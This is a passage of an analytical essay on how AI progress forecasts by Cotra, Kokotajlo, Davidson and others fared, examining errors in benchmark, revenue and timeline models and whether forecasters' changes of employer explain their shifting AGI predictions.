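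Her other forecasts show why a single measure can mislead. She was nearly right about Epoch AI's capability index, which averages many benchmarks. She expected the top score to reach 169 by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra has scored 166. But she badly underestimated one of the models' most striking abilities, mathematical research. She thought AI probably still couldn't write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

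### Right for the wrong reasons

A good model can produce a bad forecast if one number in it is wrong. After reviewing the biological anchors forecast, Astral Codex Ten concluded that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". One way to test this explanation is to correct only that number and see how much of the error disappears. The explanation only partly holds for the biological anchors model. Using measured growth rates made the forecast from Tom Davidson's version about five years earlier, but getting to 2030 also took a new estimate of how much compute AGI needs.

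The same test applies to the 2025 revenue forecast. Respondents were given a combined revenue of $4.7 billion for the three companies, but this used an old figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth. Applied to the correct total, that growth rate would have given about $22 billion, still far short of the actual $30.4 billion. The outdated figure therefore caused less than half of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

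A flawed model can also produce an accurate forecast. The original timeline model behind *AI 2027* had a median of August 2027 for a superhuman coder, and fixing its mistakes moved the median to November 2029. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the original will look more accurate than the corrected version. Luck may also have contributed to the survey's nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast. Respondents who answered after OpenAI announced o3 could start from a score of about 24%, but the publicly released version scored only about 10%. Starting too high may have made up for expecting too little progress afterwards.

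Checking the steps of a forecast as well as its final answer makes such accidents easier to spot. The steps are easiest to check when the forecaster has published the calculation, as Cotra and the AI Futures Project did. When an executive gives only a date, or a survey respondent gives only a median, people may not learn why the forecast was right or wrong.

### Forecasters who changed employer

Cotra changed her forecasting method before she changed employers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that employers determine forecasting methods. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) describes her as a former technical AI safety lead at Open Philanthropy. She probably joined METR between her January 2026 post, which referred to its staff as "they", and 5 March, when she called it the place "where I now work". But the January post already extrapolated METR's time horizons, and she had been forecasting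 benchmark scores since December 2024.

A better explanation for the change is that METR published its trend only in March 2025, and within a year she was using it. She also still asked the foundation's kind of question. In the January post, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of AI that outperformed the world's leading expert in every field.

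Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts are even harder to explain by where he worked. His median date moved earlier mostly before he joined OpenAI, though the last shift, to 2027, could reflect what he saw or heard inside the company. After he left in April 2024, his forecasts moved later, to about 2030 according to Sarma and colleagues, who regard this as a healthy response to evidence. During 2026 his dates moved earlier again, although he hadn't gone back to an AI company, which weakens a sceptic's argument that they had moved later because he was no longer exposed to OpenAI's optimism.

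Kokotajlo's method also changed while he was at the AI Futures Project, where he went from relying on time horizons to combining them with revenue and coding uplift. According to Lifland and colleagues, one reason was that people disagreed strongly about whether the time-horizon trend would keep accelerating. Leaving OpenAI affected Kokotajlo's credentials more than his method. News stories such as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) introduce him as a former OpenAI employee.

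Other moves show no single pattern. Davidson went from Open Philanthropy to Forethought and kept building growth models, but estimated faster software progress. Nikola Jurkovic, who had extrapolated METR's time horizons for *AI 2027*, was helping METR measure them by November 2026 and is listed as a contributor to the update by Kinniment and colleagues. Of the people who worked on the time-horizon paper by Kwa and colleagues, one left for Anthropic and another for a company called Ohm Chip. Erdil, who is known for long timelines, left Epoch AI to co-found Mechanize, which aims to automate all work and might be expected to favour short ones.

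Forecasters who kept the same employer also changed their minds. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the historical 210 days but not dramatically faster. In 2026 his employer, Redwood Research, raised its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, citing what new models could do. Since forecasts changed this much without a change of employer, it is hard to attribute the changes in Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts to their new jobs. A job could still have influenced which evidence they saw first, and METR's staff in particular have seen results from inside Anthropic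 that other forecasters can't check.
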